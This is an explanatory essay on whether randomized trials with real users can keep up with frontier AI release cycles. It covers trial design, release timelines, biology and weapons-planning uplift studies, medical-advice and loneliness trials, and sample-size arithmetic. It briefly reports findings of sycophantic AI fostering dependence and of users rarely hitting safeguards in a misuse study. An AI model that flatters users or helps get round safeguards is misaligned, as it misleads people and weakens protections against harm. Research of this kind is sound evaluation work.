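# Can randomized trials with real users keep pace with frontier AI releases?

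## What a randomized trial of an AI model measures and what keeping pace would mean

A randomized trial assigns people to different conditions by chance and then compares their outcomes. Researchers now run these trials on general-purpose AI models, the systems behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to learn whether a model makes programmers faster, helps doctors, or enables a novice to do something dangerous in a laboratory. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, but a careful trial can take a team a year. Whether trials could become a routine part of releasing a model depends on what they measure and which deadline they have to meet.

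### Why assignment by chance supports a causal claim

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new assistant helps people fill in a tax form correctly more often than its old one. (The numbers here are invented.) Of its 1,000 users, 400 are practised and would succeed 80% of the time with either assistant. The other 600 would succeed 50% of the time with either, so the new assistant makes no difference. If the company lets people choose, and the practised users all pick the new assistant while the rest pick the old one, it will see 80% success with the new assistant and 50% with the old, a 30-point gap caused entirely by who chose which assistant.

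If a computer instead assigns each user to a group by coin toss, about 200 practised users land in each group, both groups succeed about 62% of the time, and the false gap disappears. The company does not need to know who is practised, or even that practice matters. Random assignment balances the groups, on average, on every trait, including traits that nobody thought to measure.

Statisticians express this through potential outcomes. Each user has two: Y(new), the result with the new assistant, and Y(old), the result with the old one. The effect on that user is Y(new) − Y(old), and nobody can observe it, because each user gets only one assistant. The company can observe a difference between group averages, and that difference has two parts:

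observed difference = [average of Y(new) − Y(old) among users who got the new assistant] + [average Y(old) among users who got the new assistant − average Y(old) among users who got the old one]

The first bracket is the effect. The second is the head start that one group would have had anyway, which was 30 points when users chose for themselves and is zero on average when a coin toss assigns them to groups.

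A randomized trial of an AI assistant assumes that the assistant stays the same throughout the study and that one person's assignment doesn't affect another person's result. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies and concluded that both assumptions are unusually hard to meet with AI models, because models change quickly and AI tools are everywhere.

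Each condition in a trial is called an arm, and the control is the arm that the others are compared with. In the example, the control is the old assistant. The estimand is the exact effect that the trial sets out to measure, including what is tested, what it is compared with, for whom and over what time. For the tax form, it might be the change in the share of adult subscribers who file a correct form within four weeks when the company gives them the new assistant instead of the old one. Small changes in that definition produce a different number. If the control were no assistant, the effect would probably be larger, because it would include everything the old assistant already did for people. The definition also makes this an effect of being given the new assistant, whether or not people use it.

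Chance also adds some noise to the result. If 60% of the 500 people in the control arm succeed and 68% of the 500 in the other arm do, the gap of 8 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 points.

### How a trial differs from other tests

Most tests of new models don't compare groups of people in this way. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give directly to the model. It is quick to repeat on each new model, and it measures what the model can produce without a user who might misread the answer, ask the wrong question or ignore good advice. The two kinds of evidence can differ widely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an essay in February 2026 that describes such a case, written by one of the people behind a large laboratory trial with novices. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed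 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet access to AI did not significantly raise the novices' success across the trial's core tasks.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. A single success proves that a failure is possible, which can be reason enough to fix it. But it doesn't measure how often ordinary use leads to that failure, or how much the model added to what the tester could have done without it. Paskov and colleagues note that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate.

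In a survey, people report what they think a model did for them. This is useful, and many trials record outcomes with questionnaires, but a satisfied user can't know how the same week would have gone with the other assistant. In a before-and-after comparison, the company measures results directly, recording success in March with the old assistant and in April with the new one. But between March and April, people gain practice, the tax deadline gets closer and some users leave, so the difference includes the effects of these changes too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about organisations. A firm that adopts AI and then improves may have reorganised at the same time, or its keenest staff may have adopted first.

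### Ordinary users and stand-ins for attackers

Researchers often call these trials human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, but the term's meaning varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has applied it to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has used "uplift" for improvement from one model version to the next, with no people involved. Paskov and colleagues, several of them from RAND, keep the broad sense but call the term a misnomer because some studies find no improvement.

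Randomized trials of AI models are of two kinds. Some measure effects on ordinary users, such as programmers, students, patients, or people who talk to chatbots. Participants in these trials can come from the population that the result is about, and the natural control is the previous model or no AI. Other trials test whether a model would help someone cause serious harm. Researchers can't recruit actual attackers, so volunteers stand in for them and attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills. The control group usually has internet access but no AI, because an attacker would have the internet anyway.

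In a misuse study, the participants therefore differ much more from the people the study is about. Results from novices are weak evidence about a team of trained biologists, and volunteers may try less hard, or learn the tool less well, than someone with a motive. Publication also differs. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16, for security or commercial reasons.

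When a trial's results are useful depends on which effect it measures. A developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards against biological misuse wants the results before release, because a single case of misuse could do serious harm. Effects on ordinary users, such as growing dependence or slower learning, may take months of use to appear, so a trial before release may have little to detect.

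### How quickly two developers release and retire models

Dates for Claude come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and *Model deprecations* and, for the newest model, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most OpenAI release dates come from the company's *Changelog* for its API, the interface through which other software reaches a model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the earlier withdrawals from ChatGPT, and OpenAI lists API shutdowns separately. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which both reproduce OpenAI's notices, supply the later withdrawals and the date of GPT-6.2.

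The count includes the first general-purpose model under each new OpenAI version number and Anthropic's larger models, Opus and Fable. It excludes coding variants and small models. A dash means these notices give no date.

| Model | Release | Days since previous | Exit from chat app (days after release) | End of API access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | | 13 Feb 2026 (190) | 11 Dec 2026 |
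| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | 11 Mar 2026 (118) | 1 Apr 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | 12 Jun 2026 (183) | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 Mar 2026 | 82 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | 50 | 14 Oct 2026 (173) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 76 | 23 Dec 2026, planned (167) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 Sep 2026 | 26 | – | – |
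| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 Nov 2026 | 49 | – | – |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | | 16 Jan 2026 (164) | 5 Aug 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | – | not before 24 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | – | not before 5 Feb 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | – | not before 16 Apr 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | – | not before 28 May 2027 |
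| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | – | not before 9 Jun 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 45 | – | not before 24 Jul 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 39 | – | not before 1 Sep 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 21 | – | not before 22 Sep 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 48 | – | not before 9 Nov 2027 |

The median gap between frontier releases is 50 days at OpenAI and 45 at Anthropic, or about six to seven weeks. Anthropic's median falls to 24 days, across 16 launches, if the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models are included, and rises to 65 days if only Opus models are counted. Releases are more frequent across the industry as a whole. In autumn 2026, Palazzolo counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within a month in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*.

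Market life, the time until a developer replaces a model as the default or withdraws it, is harder to measure because developers phase models out in steps. A model stops being the newest after six to nine weeks, but its successor may not reach everyone immediately. OpenAI, for example, first gave GPT-5.6 Sol only to paying ChatGPT users. The six models with a known removal date from the chat app stayed there for 118 to 190 days, with a median of 170, a little under six months. This median is probably an underestimate because it excludes models that are still available. OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for August 2026, 16 months after the model's release, though by May 2026 only paying users could reach it, through a settings menu.

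API access lasts longest, at 12 months for Opus 4.1 and about 16 months for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the announced schedule. Anthropic says its models have typically gone about a year from release to deprecation. But these periods are not guaranteed. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it nineteen days later, on 1 July 2026.

### The pre-release window

The time between the end of training and public release is shorter than any of these periods. METR's February 2026 essay put the gap between finishing training and planning deployment at "days or few weeks". This is an experienced researcher's estimate, without figures for particular models, and outsiders cannot check it against developers' release notes, which do not say when training ended. Planning also comes before release, which may add some time. Even if the window is twice as long as estimated, it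 is too short for the trial that prompted the estimate, in which 153 participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks.

Developers set this timetable and can change it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least six weeks before pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Because the delay comes before training, it does not by itself give anyone more time to test the finished model. But it is about as long as the usual gap between releases, and a company that can wait six weeks before training could in principle wait as long after it.

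### Three standards of keeping pace

People who say that trials are too slow, or fast enough, often have different deadlines in mind. There are at least three.

The *pre-release standard* requires a result within the pre-release window, in time to affect whether and how the developer releases the model. The *market-life standard* requires a result while people are still using the model, in time to change its safeguards, its instructions or the advice that users get. The *successor standard* requires a result that still informs decisions about the next model, even if the tested model is no longer available.

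The stages of a trial are design and piloting, ethics approval, recruitment, follow-up (when participants use the model and researchers record outcomes), analysis and publication. Only some of these stages have to fit inside each deadline.

| Stage | Pre-release standard | Market-life standard | Successor standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and piloting | Can come earlier | Can come earlier | Once, then reuse |
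| Ethics approval | Can come earlier, if the board accepts a protocol for a model that does not exist yet | Can come earlier, on the same condition | Can cover repeated rounds |
| Recruitment | Must be complete when training ends | Can begin before or at launch | Any time before the round starts |
| Follow-up | Must fit | Must fit | Must end before the successor decision |
| Analysis | Must fit | Must fit | Must end before the successor decision |
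| Publication | Not needed; a private report to the developer is enough | Needed in time if outsiders are to act | Needed in time if outsiders are to act |

Under the pre-release standard, follow-up and analysis are the limiting stages. If the window is three weeks and analysis takes one, participants can use the model for two. That is long enough for a trial in which people do one task in one sitting, but too short to measure effects that build up over months. This schedule also requires a team with a finished protocol and several hundred people on call. The laboratory trial in METR's essay started without that preparation, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year.

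Whether a trial meets the market-life standard depends heavily on which event counts as the model's exit from the market. An eight-week follow-up that starts on launch day ends on day 56, by which time the developer has typically released a newer model. The 170 days in the chat app leave the same trial another 114 days for late recruitment, analysis and a report. If design begins only at launch and the whole project takes a year, the model has usually left the app before there is a result, and its API access may be ending too.

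Notice periods for retiring models also limit trials that use the API. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, which is four days longer than the eight-week follow-up. It acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies.

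The successor standard allows the most time for a trial but relies most heavily on inference. METR's essay proposes something close to it, with in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, alongside the release schedule, to help validate the benchmarks that developers can still run on every model in between. At the current rate, each developer would release three or four major models between trials. The trial would have to support conclusions about all of them through an assumed link between benchmark scores and what people achieve. Each trial provides only one data point on that link, so it would take several trials to learn whether it holds.

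Some trial results also apply to later models better than others. If a model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous task, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably does too. A finding that the model gives no help is only weak evidence that its successor won't, and the evidence gets weaker as the jump in capability grows. The essay makes its proposal conditional on release decisions being meaningfully reversible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem six months later, but a developer that has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot take them back.

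## What trials with people have found and how long each took

The laboratory trial behind METR's essay is a useful case for testing these deadlines, because the researchers published nearly all of its dates. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it to learn whether AI models help beginners with the practical skills involved in producing a virus. The full account comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLM stands for large language model.)

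### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The team recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All took a four-hour course on using AI models. The team then randomly assigned 77 to an arm with AI and the internet, and 76 to a control arm with the internet alone. Participants worked in the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for 39 sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Three of their five tasks, called the core sequence, used low-risk materials to approximate the main skills needed to make a virus. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to work out which materials to use.

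Network filters blocked AI tools in the control arm. Four of the 76 people in that arm later reported some AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which arm had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine finishers, the comparison is extremely imprecise. The data are compatible with AI users finishing at anywhere from a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

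On the separate tasks, by contrast, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, reports higher success with AI on four of the five. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widens to 80% against 63% and is statistically significant. That comparison deserves less weight because it excludes people after randomization, so the remaining groups may no longer match.

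The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74, a drop of about a quarter, to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is better evidence about the plausible size of the effect than about whether there is one. They also tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks, and the AI arm was ahead on 21 of them. A modest benefit seems likely to me, and a very large one unlikely.

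The trial had too little statistical power to settle the question. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Active Site planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish the core sequence. About 75 people per arm are enough to detect a gap that wide. But only 6.6% of the control arm finished, about a third of the assumed rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that at this lower rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which would have raised completion to about 12%. Even for a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%, power was only 73%.

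Outside forecasters also expected AI to make more difference to completion than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that forecasters in the companion survey predicted 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. Benchmark results had also suggested a larger effect. METR gives o3 outscoring most expert virologists as a reason for running the trial, but AI made little difference to completion.

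The participants' records may help explain this result. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten people in the AI arm never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, and people who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Between week two and week eight, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped.

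Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, and the trial cannot distinguish between them. One is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. The other is that the participants may have needed more practice at prompting than a four-hour course gave them, in which case a more determined group could have gained more from the same models.

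Participants in the AI arm gained access to two new models during the trial. GPT-5 was available from 7 August, for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August, for the last five. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to whatever the three companies offered that summer, mostly models released before it began, and cannot isolate the effect of GPT-5. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the final session.

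### The same worry tested at a computer

Eight days later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They work mainly at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Their 57 novices did biology tasks entirely on computers, some with several AI models and some with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

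That figure is a ratio of odds, so the gain in accuracy itself is somewhat smaller. Internet-only novices answered about 5% of questions correctly:

odds without AI = 5 / 95 ≈ 0.053

odds with AI ≈ 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

accuracy with AI ≈ 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 18%

The paper's own adjusted figure is a little over 17%. Accuracy rose about three and a half times; the comparable figure from Active Site is 1.4, so the difference is still large.

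The main reason is probably the kind of task. On a computer task, the model can supply the whole answer, and the person only has to pass it on. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In a laboratory, the person still has to do all the physical work, even with a correct answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, likewise concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical execution.

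The choice of questions also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues gave people tasks from existing benchmarks, including the virology test on which o3 had beaten the experts. Models that do well on those questions by themselves will tend to help people answer them. The trial's result was in the direction the benchmarks suggested, but benchmark scores did not show how far novices would fall short of the models they were using.

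One task went against the pattern, with similar scores of 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Both arms received the scientific paper that contained the key method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search, which is where AI is most useful. This fits the explanation above, but it is only weak evidence because a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

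The study is also less of a randomized trial than its headline suggests. Researchers randomly assigned the 47 people with programming experience to a condition, and each usually did one task. The other ten answered all the written questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI in a fixed order. This is a reasonable design because it lets researchers compare each person with themselves, but it means much of the evidence rests on ten people. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of four question sets, but this comparison needs care because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices often had up to an hour and a half.

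Zhang and colleagues emphasize safeguards most, reporting that 89.6% of the AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. The figure is based on what people wrote about their work, so it includes anyone who did not mention a problem. It is a reason for concern, but a direct test of the safeguards would be much stronger evidence.

### A large study before release

Unlike the two biology trials, a study by Amazon could affect the release of the model it tested. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants wrote plans for fictional attacks, and nobody carried out any part of them.

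One group planned with internet access only, and another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model and then revised the same plan with it, so the researchers could measure separately whether the model helps people create a plan and whether it helps them improve one. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale in both comparisons.

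Only the radiological plans met that standard. Before wider deployment, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filter, and the revised model no longer crossed the thresholds in follow-up tests. This is the clearest case here of a large human study changing a model before most users had it.

The researchers tried to balance the groups on previous experience with AI, which protects less against differences between the groups than random assignment does. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that expert ratings of a written plan are projections. The Active Site result is a reason to take that limitation seriously, since help with information may not lead to success in practice.

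The study also shows that the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated a substantial share of the AI-assisted work as expert-level in all four fields, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry, but material uplift appeared in only one.

### Medical advice to the public

Misuse studies have to rely on stand-ins. Studies of medical advice can recruit the public directly, although researchers still have to decide whether to use real illnesses or written scenarios. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used written scenarios in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, and randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four arms. Participants in three of the arms used an AI model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). Those in the control arm could use any source they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine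 or a trusted health website.

Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. For each one, they said what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control arm's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not reliably different from the control arm's rate.

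In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition to participants about 69% of the time, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Users then left many of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the person's opening message left out important details. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but only one was told to seek emergency care.

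This trial offers the most direct evidence on whether cheaper tests could have predicted the result, because Bean and colleagues tried two. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. The models usually passed, but exam scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to scores below 20% among users. The team then replaced the human participants with AI-simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, the simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to human scores, and their scores for choosing the level of care were weakly related.

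So a developer could not have used either test to predict which scenarios would go wrong for users. A better simulation might do so, since this one used a single model and a simple prompt. The trial is also limited evidence about real patients, who know their own symptoms and have much more at stake than someone paid £2.25 to read a scenario.

Fieldwork ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024, and the journal article appeared almost sixteen months later, on 9 February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

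### Loneliness, dependence and giving up AI

Testing for effects on someone's social life takes longer than testing a medical question, which takes minutes. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI looked for such effects in a 28-day trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three types of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

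With time spent held constant, people using either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people using text. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. These differences were all small. People with a voice chatbot also used it for longer, partly because of the assignment itself. Results that hold time constant therefore don't show the overall effect of offering someone a voice instead of text.

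Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were already lonely may have talked more.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but cannot establish whether using ChatGPT at all is good or bad for people. Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

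In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for fourteen days or for one. The one-day group served as the control. Having the control group stop briefly made the two groups' experiences more alike and was meant to reduce the number of people who quit the study when they learned their assignment.

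A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the trial tested everyday use rather than AI companionship.

After two weeks, loneliness had fallen 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day arm. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average, so this is a small difference. People in that arm also reported more social support and met others in person more often. Some described asking family or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Working time, mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Two weeks after the study period ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

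I think this is good evidence that an effect exists, but weaker evidence about its size. The researchers chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found, although repeated surveys added some precision. More people dropped out of the control arm, where 74% completed the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 86% in the fourteen-day arm. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar estimates, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. Participants also knew which arm they were in and reported their own loneliness. The study admitted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which leaves out those who would find stopping hardest.

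Benchmarks had not predicted these effects, and the usual ones could not have, because the effects depend on what people do with the rest of their day.

Two other large projects varied how a model behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) covers five studies with 3,075 participants in total. Over three weeks of talking to sycophantic AI, which readily affirms whatever users believe, people became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When offered a choice of styles, most still preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

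*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They enrolled 1,506 UK adults in a single-exposure study, and 86.5% of them returned a month later. A separate study of repeated exposure had 2,028 people sign up.

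Trials of a trait, such as sycophancy, may stay relevant for longer than trials of a particular model version. Applying a result about GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 requires further argument, but a result about sycophancy applies, at least roughly, to any later model that is similarly sycophantic, and developers can measure sycophancy without recruiting participants. This assumes that people respond to the trait in the same way when the rest of the model has changed.

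### How long the results took to appear

The table lists these trials in order of publication. "Wait" is the time from the end of fieldwork to publication, and a dash means no date is available. The wait for the Scale AI and SecureBio study is an estimate. Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025, halfway through that study's data collection, and the longer part of the fieldwork took two months.

| Trial | Participants | Fieldwork | Published | Wait | Were the tested models still current? |
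|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use, MIT and OpenAI (Fang and colleagues) | 981 | 28 days per person | 25 Mar 2025 | – | Yes. GPT-5 came out over four months later |
| Medical advice, Oxford (Bean and colleagues) | 1,298 | 21 Aug–14 Oct 2024 (55 days) | 9 Feb 2026 | 483 days | No. OpenAI had since released GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Laboratory skills, Active Site (Hong and colleagues) | 153 | 26 Jun–22 Aug 2025 (58 days) | 18 Feb 2026 | 180 days | No. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had left the chat apps |
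| Computer tasks, Scale AI and SecureBio (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 | About two months | 26 Feb 2026 | About 8 months | No. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models had replaced o3 and Opus 4 |
| Sycophantic AI (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 3,075 in five studies | Three weeks in the long study | May 2026 | – | – |
| Attack planning, Amazon (Gupta and colleagues) | 527 | – | Jul 2026 | – | Tested before release, then modified |
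| Giving up AI (Zhao and colleagues) | 625 | 6 May–7 Jul 2026 (63 days) | Nov 2026 | About 4 months | No single model tested. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest during fieldwork, had left ChatGPT |

In the three trials with complete dates, fieldwork took eight or nine weeks. Publication came at least four months after the last participant finished, and almost sixteen months after in the Oxford trial. Journal review accounts for some of that difference, since the other two papers appeared as preprints, before a journal had reviewed them.

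Much of that wait matters less to a developer than to the public. Active Site's last session was 83 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. A private report within those 83 days would have arrived while GPT-5 was still OpenAI's newest model, although most of the data would have concerned older models. The deactivation trial's fieldwork began after the release of GPT-5.5 and ended two days before GPT-5.6 Sol came out. Nothing suggests that the researchers planned this timing, and a trial that started a month later would still have been running when the new model came out.

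These figures leave out the preparation before the first session. A team that repeats a trial can reuse much of that work, but an AI trial may need new test material. The Oxford team wrote new medical scenarios so that the models could not have seen them in training, and published the full texts with the article. Newer models may have seen those texts, so a repeat would need new scenarios, and doctors would have to agree on the answers again.

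## How many participants a trial needs and what it costs

Active Site recruited enough people to detect the large benefit it expected from AI, but too few to detect a modest one. Any team that tests a new model also has to decide how many people to recruit before it starts. A trial that is too small will probably miss the effect, while a larger one costs more and takes longer to recruit.

### Calculating the sample size

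To choose a trial's size, researchers first set limits on two risks. The first is finding a significant difference when the model makes none. This limit is usually 5%, which a two-sided test splits equally between false findings of benefit and harm. The second is missing a real effect. If researchers accept a 20% risk of this, the trial has 80% statistical power.

For an outcome that each person either achieves or doesn't, such as filing a correct tax form, a standard formula gives the number of people needed:

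n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm. The success rate is p₁ in the control arm and p₂ in the other, so p₁ − p₂ is the effect the trial has to detect. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary by chance, and this variation is greatest when the success rate is 50%.

The two z values come from the bell curve that describes chance errors, and are measured in standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). For a two-sided 5% test, z_α is 1.96, because if the true effect is zero, an estimate will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero 5% of the time. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842, because a true effect 0.842 standard errors beyond that cut-off will produce a significant result in 80% of trials.

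Suppose half of users succeed with the old assistant and the developer wants to detect a rise to 55%:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.05²

n = 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The trial needs about 1,560 people per arm, or 3,120 in all. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly longer formula that comes to 1,565 per arm. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about p₁, which researchers have to guess before they have any data.

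The table applies the shorter formula to other cases, with rounded results.

| Rates in the two arms | People per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 55 | 110 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 770 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| 50% and 52.5% | 6,270 | 12,500 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | 78,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 471,000 |

A bad guess about p₁ can ruin a trial, as happened at Active Site. Hong and colleagues suggest that the protocols were much harder for novices than expert judgment and pilot tests had indicated. On the second day, the team had to relax the pipetting standard participants needed to meet before moving on.

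With the control arm's completion rate of 6.6%, the formula gives about 400 people per arm to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The trial used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI and so needs fewer people, but it still needed about 315 per arm, about four times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots, or longer trials that give more people time to finish. They also cite evidence that social science forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects, so a team that plans around expert forecasts will often recruit too few people.

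### Comparing a new model with a slightly older one

The formula squares the difference between the arms, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the sample. This makes successive models much harder to compare with each other than with no AI. If 50% of people succeed without AI, 60% with last month's model and 62.5% with the new one, a trial needs 385 people per arm to detect the old model's benefit over no AI, and about 5,960 per arm to detect the new model's further gain.

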